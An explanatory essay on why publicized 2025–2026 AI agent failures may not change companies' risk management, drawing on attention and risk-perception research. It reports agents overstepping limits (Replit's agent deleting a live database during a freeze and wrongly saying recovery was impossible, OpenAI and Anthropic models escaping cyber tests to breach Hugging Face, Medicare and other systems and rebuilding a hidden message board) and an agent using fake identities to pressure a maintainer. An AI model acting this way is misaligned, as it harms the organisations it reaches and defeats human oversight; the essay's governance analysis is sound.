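# Why publicized AI agent failures may not change how companies manage risk

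## AI agent failures and what a change in risk posture looks like

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in other systems, such as editing records or running code, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, research questions on the web, help staff with technical problems and sift through security logs. In 2025 and 2026, agents from several well-known technology companies deleted data, exposed it or broke into other organizations' computers. The press covered these failures heavily, but companies kept deploying agents.

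Anyone who manages, insures or audits AI agents has to judge whether an incident elsewhere is a good reason for a company to handle risk differently, and find out whether the company did. The second task can be hard because a company can discuss an incident for months without changing any agent's access.

### Why an agent's mistake can do more damage than a chatbot's

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, somebody still has to believe it and act on it before it does harm, and that person may catch the error. An agent can act on its own error without that check, because it holds credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open other systems). For example, if a developer asks for help clearing out a test database, an agent with enough access could pick the wrong database and empty it, whereas a chatbot that made the same mistake would only give the developer a bad command that they could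 catch before running it.

Errors can also build on one another. After one of the 2026 incidents, Scimex published comments from an expert who said the danger lay in the whole sequence of actions, in which the agent found a weakness, adapted, obtained credentials and moved through several systems. The expert argued that testing one output at a time would miss this, and that the same agent might behave very differently with other tools, more time or fewer safeguards.

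How much damage an agent can do therefore depends a good deal on choices the company makes. The company sets the agent's autonomy, meaning the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. It also chooses the controls, which are measures that prevent, limit or detect harm, such as access limits, human approvals and logs. A company that buys its AI model from someone else usually can't retrain it, but it can change the agent's autonomy and controls.

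### The main failures, July 2025 to September 2026

When an AI agent does something unintended or unauthorized, the event is an "own incident" for the company that runs the agent and a "publicized failure" for every other company that hears about it through the news or a disclosure. Most companies know the events below only as publicized failures.

Replit sells a tool that lets people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing the tool when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to block all changes. Lemkin disclosed the loss in a post on X dated 18 July, which SFist (2025) reproduced. The agent had told him that restoring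 the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand, so the harm was limited to lost time and a bad scare.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a review of what had happened. Over that weekend, Replit had started to separate customers' development databases from their live ones automatically, which limits what the agent can reach even when it ignores its instructions.

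In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question from an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours staff without authorization could open systems that held sensitive company and user data. The Information broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company rated the event at its second-highest level of severity and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. A chatbot could have caused much of this accident, since a person carried out the harmful step. The agent's own contribution was to post the advice before anyone had reviewed it, though the post was labeled as AI-generated. The Decoder also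 mentions an Amazon case from the previous December, in which agents' code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of one of the company's tools.

A much more serious case followed in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to find the answers to the test.

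The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, when the company knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on 26 August and dates the decisive security alert at OpenAI to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. As early as late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent reaching the internet and exchanging messages it should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message exchange or what it meant, and testing resumed.

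Hugging Face's later forensic report, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), found little damage to customers. The agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it still had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and report the matter to law enforcement. The investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions, or more than 160 an hour over four and a half days. Most of them achieved nothing, as *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes, but an agent can easily sustain a pace that would exhaust a human intruder. The models also got into four accounts on four other online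 services, and into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

On 3 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion, as Taha (2026) reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. That was roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue, which Techzine's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* put at about $150 million. The sale is poor proof that a publicized breach costs a company little, although an executive could take it that way. Hugging Face was the victim and had caught the intruder itself, and nobody outside the deal knows what Nvidia would have offered without the breach.

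Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing its own records of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. Within a day its staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) published the findings on 30 July. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, and a security company's credentials leaked. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

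Anthropic began notifying the organizations on 27 July. Two said they had not detected the activity, PBS reported, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Without the review, these break-ins might well have stayed unknown, so the publicized failures are probably the ones somebody looked for or could not miss. On 6 August, Meta became the third large developer to acknowledge that its agents had acted in unintended ways, as Osmonbekov reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

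The Australian case began before the Hugging Face intrusion and became public more than two months after it. An OpenAI research team had assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent gained unauthorized access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that three other government systems may have been compromised.

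Much of the anger was about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and ordered an urgent review.

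The documented damage in these cases is modest, but most of the documentation comes from companies that benefit if the damage looks small. OpenAI did bring in outsiders. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check its account of the intrusion, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study of the models' behavior. Little is public about the Meta incident beyond a leaked report and a spokesperson's account.

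### Five measures of risk posture

Risk posture is how much risk a company accepts in practice. It shows in the company's permissions, controls, spending and decisions to stop or proceed, not in a statement of values. An outsider with reasonable access, such as an auditor or a large customer, can check five things, but needs a dated record of each from before and after the incident.

What leaders discuss is the easiest to observe, through board agendas, minutes and public remarks. On 23 September, the day before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at the United Nations Security Council and called for strong global standards on AI safeguards. A speech like that is evidence of what is on a leader's mind, but an auditor can't learn from it what any agent can access.

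Written policy comes next. It sets out who may deploy an agent, for what purpose, and what staff must do when one misbehaves. Policies differ greatly in how much they bind. "Use agents responsibly" requires no specific action, but some rules are precise enough that an outsider can check the logs to see whether staff followed them. For example, under its new procedure for the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

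Agent permissions cover which systems each agent can read, change or delete from, and which actions need a person's approval. Replit's separation of databases falls into this category, as does much of the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarizes that advice, which includes keeping human approval for high-impact actions and extending autonomy only as confidence grows. Comparing two exports of a company's access settings, taken six months apart, would show whether it had followed the advice.

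Companies can put money, staff time and computing power into controls. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work after July and put more computing power into monitoring its models. Resources for agent controls are a better sign of a changed risk posture than the overall security budget, which can grow for reasons unrelated to agents.

Decisions to slow or stop work are the hardest to fake because the company has to give something up. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records in its review. OpenAI paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Both companies were responding to their own incidents under intense public scrutiny, so their decisions are weak evidence of what an ordinary company does after reading the news. Anthropic's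 decision to search its records is better evidence, because the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, before Anthropic knew of any incident of its own. Even then, Anthropic could easily see the resemblance, since both companies were running the same kind of test.

If a company doesn't stop any of its agents after an incident, that alone proves little about how it manages risk. Agents that can only read public documents may not be worth stopping, and a company that set tight permissions from the start may appear not to react because it had already prepared.

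A hypothetical insurer has 40 agents, 12 of which can change live records such as policies and claims. Together the agents complete 600,000 runs a year, where a run is one task from start to finish. The insurer's directors read about the Hugging Face intrusion and want to respond. The table shows one way the next six months could go.

| Measure | Before the news | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
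| What leaders discuss | Agents never on the board's agenda | Agents on the agenda every quarter |
| Written policy | General computing policy only | New policy requiring "appropriate oversight" of agents |
| Agent permissions | 12 of 40 agents can change live records | 12 of 40 |
| Spending on controls | No budget for agent controls | No budget |
| Decisions to slow or stop | No agent paused, no launch delayed | None |

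This is a symbolic response, a visible step that leaves daily practice unchanged. It need not involve bad faith. If runs are spread evenly across the agents, the 12 with write access account for 180,000 runs a year, or about 490 a day. If a person spent one minute approving each run, that would take 3,000 hours a year, close to two full-time jobs, and every approval would add a wait. The agenda item takes the board perhaps an hour a quarter. A less time-consuming change to permissions might exist, such as requiring approval only for deletions or large payments, but somebody has to find it and argue for it with the teams that like things as they are.

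### What an incident has to get through

A series of questions determines whether a publicized failure changes a company's risk posture, and an unfavorable answer to any of them prevents the change.

News of an agent failure may not reach anyone with authority over a company's agents. A security analyst at the insurer may read about Hugging Face on the day the story breaks, while the executive who approves agent access never hears of it.

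Companies that hear of a failure may not judge it relevant to them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told companies that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern," though they did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The insurer does not test models on cyberattacks and could fairly conclude that the Hugging Face case has little to do with it. The Replit case is more relevant because 12 of the insurer's agents can alter live records.

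Lemkin got his data back, so managers may disagree about whether the incident is a warning. Some will see a system that recovers from mistakes, while others will see an agent that could reach a live database during a code freeze.

If a company acts on a publicized agent failure, the change should show up in permissions, spending or a decision to stop using an agent. Not acting may be reasonable if the company has checked its existing controls and found them good enough, but it should be able to provide evidence of that check.

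A change in risk posture also has to last. By late August OpenAI was slowly restarting some of the research work it had halted, under new controls. One would expect any company that means to stay in business to restart. Keeping the controls will be harder a year or so later, when a deadline is close, the controls are slowing people down and nobody has written about the incident for months.

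## Checking whether the incident reached the people who decide

Many people at a company can know about an agent failure elsewhere without the company acting on it. The news has to reach someone who can change an agent's permissions, and at a time when that person is dealing with the subject. Management researchers study this as organizational attention, the limited set of issues that a company's decision makers take up. The company's structure, routines and channels shape that set.

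### How a company directs its managers' attention

*Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997), an influential account, builds on Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that people can consider only a few things at a time and that their organizations influence which ones. Attention in this sense includes noticing an issue, interpreting it, and spending time and effort on it and on possible responses. An executive who reads about a breach in the news and then moves on has only noticed it.

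Ocasio's first principle is that decision makers act on what they attend to. People who concentrate on one issue handle it faster and more accurately, but are less likely to notice or act on others. Suppose the head of claims at the insurer with 40 agents from the earlier example has a backlog after a bad storm. That manager sees agents as a way to clear the backlog and doesn't think about what they might delete. Routine makes this worse. Ocasio contrasts deliberate attention with the automatic kind that lets an experienced driver change gear without thinking. A manager who approves a batch of agent access requests every Friday may be doing so almost as automatically, without making a deliberate decision that the news from July could influence.

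The second principle is that attention depends on the situation. Ocasio's evidence is a set of field experiments in parks and parking garages by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less where the ground was clean, and less still where a single piece of litter lay on it. They also littered less after seeing someone else drop litter in a clean place. Copying can't explain that result, so the lone violation probably reminded people of the rule. News of an agent failure could also work as a reminder, but only in the right setting. Replit's deleted database is just a good story when an executive hears about it at a conference dinner, but in a meeting to approve write access for a new agent, it prompts somebody to ask which databases the agent can reach.

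The third principle is that a company's structure distributes attention. Issues travel through particular meetings, reports and budget requests, each with its own participants and agenda, so different parts of a company attend to different things. OpenAI had plenty of expertise, for example, but before the Hugging Face intrusion several groups there each knew only part of what its agents were doing. The people who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the messages between agents that another team had noticed in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. According to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026), the response on 5 July happened to clear the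 message board the agents had improvised, and within three days they had built another.

At the insurer, the security team would receive the technical advisories, the claims department would decide what its agents can do, and the purchasing department would talk to the vendor. A report on Hugging Face could reach all three without prompting anyone to ask whether 12 agents should be able to change live records.

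Ocasio's paper is theoretical, has no new data, and describes its own development as fairly primitive. The framework can explain why a company changed or why it didn't, so almost any outcome will fit it afterward. I would not use it to predict what a company will do, but it is a good guide to where to look. It also explains why a board can reasonably not discuss an incident. If the head of operations has authority over agent access and dealt with the matter in July, the directors may not need to take it up.

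### What made the chemical industry pay attention

Hoffman and Ocasio (2001), in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, asked why some outside events occupy an industry while similar ones pass it by. They chose eight environmental events and arranged them in four pairs:

- a fire on the polluted Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, and the health emergency at Love Canal, a neighborhood of Niagara Falls built around a chemical dump
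- the oil spills from the tankers Burmah Agate and Exxon Valdez
- the first Earth Day, and its twentieth anniversary
- two books, *Silent Spring*, on pesticides, and *The Limits to Growth*, on the collapse that unchecked growth might bring

They measured the US chemical industry's attention by counting articles in the trade journal *Chemical Week* during the month and the year after each event. They used articles in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* to measure outsiders' attention. They also read the coverage to see who was blamed. The last column below gives the combined count for the two newspapers.

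| Event | *Chemical Week*, first month | *Chemical Week*, first year | Two newspapers, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Cuyahoga River fire, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Love Canal, 1978 | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| Burmah Agate spill, 1979 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Exxon Valdez spill, 1989 | 0 | 2 | 232 |
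| Earth Day anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 6 | 35 |

Newspapers ran 232 articles on the Exxon Valdez spill, and *Chemical Week* ran two. An accident's size doesn't explain much either, since the two tankers spilled almost the same amount of oil, about 10.7 million gallons.

Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that one of the two ways an event got initial attention was that outsiders held the industry accountable for it. This happened at Love Canal, where the Hooker company had buried 21,800 tons of chemical waste. Newspapers blamed Hooker and began asking about other companies' dumps. But after the Cuyahoga fire, Cleveland's local paper treated the burning river as an embarrassment to the city and named no company.

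The other way an event got attention was by making people inside the industry worry about the industry's image. Nobody blamed chemical makers for the Exxon Valdez spill, but crews were using chemical products to break up the oil, and *Chemical Week* covered those products, which might fail in public. Attention was also more likely when an event involved prominent organizations or the industry's core technology.

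Only *Silent Spring* and Love Canal kept the chemical industry's attention for a year. In both cases, outsiders' accusations contradicted the industry's view of itself, and the two sides went on arguing. Chemical companies thought of themselves as scientific enterprises that improved people's lives. They could dismiss the students at the first Earth Day as ignorant of science, but Rachel Carson, who wrote *Silent Spring*, was a scientist, and other prominent scientists took up the criticism.

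Much of this attention was hostile. One *Chemical Week* editorial called the industry's critics "a motley lot," and Monsanto published a parody of Carson's book. After Love Canal the journal did start a monthly section on waste disposal, but an industry can talk about an event for a year mainly to defend itself.

The eight events show that heavy news coverage does not guarantee much attention inside an industry, since one clear counterexample is enough to establish that. They are too few to show how often blame leads to attention, or whether the pattern holds outside the chemical industry. The article counts are also small, with ten articles in a year qualifying as "sustained" attention. Hoffman and Ocasio chose the events for their variety and drew their hypotheses from the same cases, so they describe the work as developing a theory and leave the testing to others. They could see the industry's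 worries about its image only after *Chemical Week* had printed them, which makes it hard to separate those worries from the attention they supposedly caused. A trade journal's coverage also can't show what any one company did.

### Who had to answer for the July 2026 disclosures

For AI laboratories, the July 2026 disclosures had all the features that kept the chemical industry's attention. Outsiders blamed a laboratory by name. Three days after OpenAI identified its models as the source, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from within the industry, and OpenAI replied that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review. The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 'rogue' OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general called the intrusion an "AI lab leak." The incident, which OpenAI itself called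 a "warning shot," also involved the laboratories' core technology and contradicted their claim to develop it carefully.

Insurers and retailers had much less to explain. The news did reach the insurance press. On 17 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site as early as May. But the story blamed OpenAI, and no reader had to explain anything to a customer or regulator. An insurer that sells cyber cover might have taken the incident seriously as a sign of future claims, but that would do nothing about the insurer's own agents.

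Security chiefs are an exception, because their trade press covered the incident as a professional matter. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treated it as a lesson in monitoring and governance, and SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* discussed what it meant for security chiefs at British companies. In an ordinary company, the security chief is probably the executive most likely to have thought about the incident. Whether the company changes anything depends on whether that person has a say in agent permissions.

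A handful of articles is too few to show how much attention the incident got in each industry. Readers can repeat Hoffman and Ocasio's count for their own industry by searching its main trade journal for the year after July 2026 and noting who gets the blame in each article. If it is always an AI laboratory, managers in that industry have had little outside pressure to look at their own agents.

### What advisers say boards are asking

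Some evidence from inside companies comes from *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026), published on 2 October by the South African technology news site ITWeb. Anna Collard, who advises security chiefs at KnowBe4 Africa, said that "nobody I speak to is cancelling agent programmes," but that boards had begun asking what an agent could reach if it tried, whether anyone was watching it in real time, and whether the vendor running the model could prove that its containment worked.

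Those are good questions, and the first two are about the company's own permissions and controls. If Collard is right, news of the incident reached some boards, but the article doesn't report what answers they received or whether any agent lost access as a result.

Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 described a different reaction. Boards had seen the headlines and asked, through their security chiefs, for AI agents to run penetration tests, which attack a company's systems to find weak points. Such a test can be useful, but it mostly addresses the danger of an outside intruder. A board could commission one, feel that it had responded to the Hugging Face incident, and never learn what its own agents can delete. Ocasio's framework suggests why this might happen. Decision makers tend to choose from the responses already available to them, and a penetration test is a familiar product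 that vendors already sell.

Five of the six people Tredger quotes work for security or technology vendors. Their companies do best when customers worry about agents but keep using them, which is the situation they describe. Their description may still be accurate, and advisers like these do talk to many companies. But Collard's remark about cancellations is one person's impression, based on the people Collard talks to, and a company that had given up on agents would have less reason to talk to an adviser about securing them.

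### How attention fades and what a headline can push aside

Boards that asked good questions in September may have lost interest by the spring. The best-known description of this pattern is the issue-attention cycle, which Downs (1972) proposed in *Up and Down with Ecology* to explain how the American public treats domestic problems. At first, only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. Next, people realize what a solution would require, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually competing for attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although programs set up during the alarm tend to survive.

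The insurer could plausibly go through this. In August, the directors want all 40 agents reviewed. In October, they learn that having a person approve every run by the 12 agents with write access would take 3,000 hours a year, and that the claims department depends on those agents. By December, the directors have moved on to other topics.

Downs based the cycle on observation and did not measure it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, after which activity fell. But in the five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher after. The busiest periods of reorganization came during the peak of public concern or just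 after it.

Peters and Hogwood studied governments, not companies, and they point out that an agency can be reorganized while its policies stay the same. Still, their findings suggest that a burst of attention can have lasting effects, and that the time to look for them is soon after the headlines. A company that hasn't made anyone responsible for agent controls within a few months of an incident probably won't do so later without a new reason.

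Discussing a headline also takes time from other business, because meetings are short. Suppose the insurer's risk committee spends 20 minutes on technology each quarter, and in September a briefing on Hugging Face takes 15 of them. That leaves five minutes for an internal report listing nine occasions on which the insurer's own agents changed the wrong customer's record. The internal report is duller but far more informative about the insurer's risk, and a committee that hurries through it is worse informed than it would have been in a quarter without a headline. A good chair could avoid this by using the headline to introduce the internal report.

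### Four things to check

Board minutes are the obvious place to start. Comparing the meetings before and after the incident can show whether the board responded with a request that had a deadline, such as asking for a list, by the end of October, of every agent that can delete live records. A line saying that the board "noted" the incident shows only that somebody mentioned it. Minutes are often terse, so the papers that went with them are worth requesting too. If the board has delegated decisions about agent access to an operating committee, that committee's minutes matter more.

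Agenda time shows how seriously a meeting could have taken the subject. A reviewer can check how many minutes it got and what it displaced. They can also check whether the discussion drew on the company's own logs or only on press reports, because a short discussion of the company's own agents is more useful than a long one about OpenAI's.

The next step is to ask for the name of the person responsible for agent controls. That person should be able to remove an agent's access even when the team using it objects, and a relevant job title doesn't guarantee this. Tredger cites an IBM survey in which 67% of South African chief executives said they had appointed a chief AI officer, but an officer whose job is to spread the use of AI may be badly placed to restrict it. It also helps to ask the responsible person which recent incidents they looked into and what they checked afterward, because someone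 who has paid attention to the subject can answer without preparing.

The final check is whether the company has a budget line for agent controls, with an amount, a start date and a record of spending. Ocasio observes that after an executive committee adopts a plan, carrying it out takes many further decisions, and some plans are never carried out. If the insurer's new policy requires human approval for every change to a live record, the insurer has to pay someone for those 3,000 hours. If the budget has no money for them, either the approvals are not happening or people are giving them without reviewing the changes.

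## Judging whether someone else's incident applies to the company

Suppose the insurer's head of operations, who decides what its 40 agents may do, has read about the Hugging Face incident and has to judge whether it is relevant to the insurer. Psychologists have found that vivid accidents make a danger feel more likely, but also that people tend to rate their own risk as lower than other people's. A manager could easily overestimate the risk from one incident and underestimate it from another.

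### Why a vivid incident makes a risk feel larger

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability*. In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Paying people for accuracy in another version of the study didn't improve the results.

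People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember examples. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. A driver who passes an overturned car, for instance, feels for a while that crashes are likely. News coverage of AI agents can have the same effect, since journalists report the deleted database and not the runs that went well. Anthropic's review is unusual in counting both, and it found about one incident per 47,000 test runs. That rate doesn't carry over to an insurer's AI claims agents, which do different work, but it gives a better sense of scale than three news stories would.

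Availability can also make people underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing land on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Similarly, an insurance executive who thinks of agent failures as escapes from hacking tests might overlook an agent that could overwrite claims records, because the company runs no hacking tests and nothing there resembles the case the executive remembers.

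A small accident can cause more alarm than a deadly one, and ease of recall doesn't explain why. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two groups of characteristics that influence how people see a hazard. "Dread" covers dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, and "unknown" covers those that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Slovic also wrote about an accident's signal value, which is what people infer from it about future accidents. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of worse to come, while a train crash can kill many people without causing wide alarm because people understand trains.

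A strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable when the technology is new. Insurers have decades of data on house fires, so one more fire barely changes their estimates. But they have very little data on AI agents, so one well-documented incident can change their estimates a lot.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends each select and interpret parts of the news about a hazard before passing it on, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's response then has effects of its own. The radiation released at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation to the whole industry. An agent failure at another company could likewise raise an insurer's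 costs through new rules or customers' demands, even if the insurer's own agents are safe.

Kasperson and colleagues also gave examples of dangers that got too little attention, including indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. They offered a framework for research, not a finished theory. A 2015 experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues later gave it some support. As Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe it, people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk became amplified on the way.

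The word "rogue" may have had this effect on the incidents of 2026. In *'Going rogue'*, Ahmed (2026) objected that such language makes faulty software sound like a person and lets the companies that built it avoid responsibility. Ahmed also reported a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that would be worrying however it was described. An agent had invented online identities and used them to press a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

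Talk of rogue AI can make an incident seem frightening but also irrelevant, because few executives think they have a rogue agent. Katie Barnett of the security firm Toro Solutions instead described the Hugging Face attack to SC Media UK in terms of vulnerable software, excessive permissions and exposed credentials, all of which most security chiefs have dealt with.

### Why managers expect to do better than other companies

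Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Some of them must have been too optimistic, because the students' actual chances have to average out to the class average.

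Executives also seem to be too optimistic about their own companies' risks. *Unrealistic optimism on information security management*, by Ryu, Kim and Rhee, found this bias about security risks in a survey of executives in charge of information systems. The bias was larger when they compared their companies with distant ones that they shared less information with, and it was related to how controllable they thought the threats were. OpenAI is a very distant company to an insurer in Ohio. The insurer's head of operations would probably find it harder to dismiss a failure at another insurer, described by someone they know.

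Managers who believe their company's risk is below average can be correct. Suppose that 10 out of 100 companies give their agents very broad access and each has a 50% chance of a serious incident this year, while the other 90 each have a 1% chance. The average risk is 5.9%, so 90 of the 100 managers would be right to say their company's risk is below average. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) showed that unbiased answers can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons.

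Later results also count against wishful thinking as the explanation. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), participants rated themselves more likely than other people to own a home but less likely to live past 90, though most people would like both. They thought home ownership was common and living past 90 was rare, so their ratings seem to have depended more on how common they thought an event was than on how much they wanted it.

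A better way to look for overconfidence is to compare what managers believe with what is in place. *Perception deception* did this at one financial institution, using interviews with 24 employees, from tellers to executives, as well as internal policies, examiners' reports and observation of the premises after hours. The executives were too optimistic about the institution's information security, and their optimism influenced which security work got priority. The study covered only one institution, but the same method would work for agents. The company could ask the head of operations what the 12 agents with write access can do, then compare the answer with the agents' permissions.

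### The factory that had already heard about the fire

Managers can also dismiss an incident by listing how their company differs from the one where it happened. The safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods called this "distancing through differencing." Their main example is a chemical fire at a large factory that made high-tech products. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) describes the fire in detail.

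A fire started while workers were maintaining a machine in a factory's clean room. Safety systems shut off the flow of chemicals and put out the fire. Nobody was hurt, but it may have cost more than a million dollars. The company searched its files and found that a very similar fire had broken out earlier that year at one of its plants in another country.

The official report on the earlier fire had been slow and incomplete, so the company recommended faster reports. But the relevant people at the factory had heard about that fire informally as soon as it happened. They reviewed it and noted that the other plant was outside the United States, used a slightly different model of the machine and had different fire containment systems. They decided it "couldn't happen here" and did not review the factory's own hazards.

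All three differences were real, but being in another country doesn't stop a chemical from catching fire, and a better containment system limits a fire only after it has started. Workers also believed that their colleagues overseas were less skilled and less careful, but Woods and colleagues found no evidence of this. After the second fire, people on other shifts at the same factory said much the same about the shift where it happened, although one of the workers involved was among the more skilled.

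This company's excellent safety record was part of the problem. Fires with this chemical had become so rare that many operators had never seen one, and most of the people who remembered them had moved into management.

Some employees did find wider lessons. One manager noticed that the company had strict rules for the tanks, pipes and valves that delivered the flammable chemical, but the rules stopped where the chemical entered the machine. Labels were missing inside the machine that burned, so an engineer proposed checking them everywhere the company used or moved the chemical.

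The case shows how distancing works, but not how often it leads to harm. Cook and Woods studied this factory because it had a fire. Other factories may have dismissed similar reports, had no fire and so never been studied. Someone who looks only at dismissals that preceded an accident could wrongly conclude that dismissing an incident is always a mistake.

### What executives said in autumn 2026

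Alex Balazs, the chief technology officer of the financial software company Intuit, was somewhat reassured that most of the disclosed failures had happened during testing and that Anthropic and OpenAI had been willing to slow down when problems arose (Kell, 2026, *AI agents are going rogue*, Fortune, 16 September).

The Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three incidents happened during testing, which is a real difference from ordinary company use. But Replit's deleted database and Meta's forum post both came from agents doing ordinary work. The Medicare case wasn't a test either, although it didn't become public until eight days after the article appeared.

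Balazs did not use the difference as a reason to relax. Balazs said that anyone who relies on the model itself to behave well is "expecting too much of these frontier LLM companies." Intuit records every request to its AI system and every response. This is a reasonable way to discount an incident, because the controls stay in place even if the company is wrong to discount it.

Jim Fowler, chief technology and product officer at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Kell that the answer for most businesses was "secure acceleration, not slowing down," because criminals and other countries would not slow down. That may be a good reason to use agents, especially for defense, but it would apply equally after an incident ten times worse, so it can't help anyone decide whether this one is relevant. "Secure acceleration" could also describe almost any set of permissions. Other companies in the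 article, such as Cisco and Workday, had at least built systems to track their agents.

Alspach (2026) gave both sides of the question in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, written for CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers. The cases might not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced models for hacking ability, and some involved safeguards that the developers had deliberately reduced. But Kristin Lowery, who advises clients on security at Optiv, called the behavior "a repeatable risk pattern." Lowenstein Sandler had seen no established pattern in the summer's first two disclosures, but by October there were more disclosures, including cases that involved models from Meta and Google.

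Alspach also asked what ordinary businesses should expect if AI companies with expert safety teams keep losing control of their agents. It's a fair question, but AI companies also take on much harder problems. An insurer whose agents update addresses could have a weaker security team and still face less danger than an AI company that asks powerful models to break into computers.

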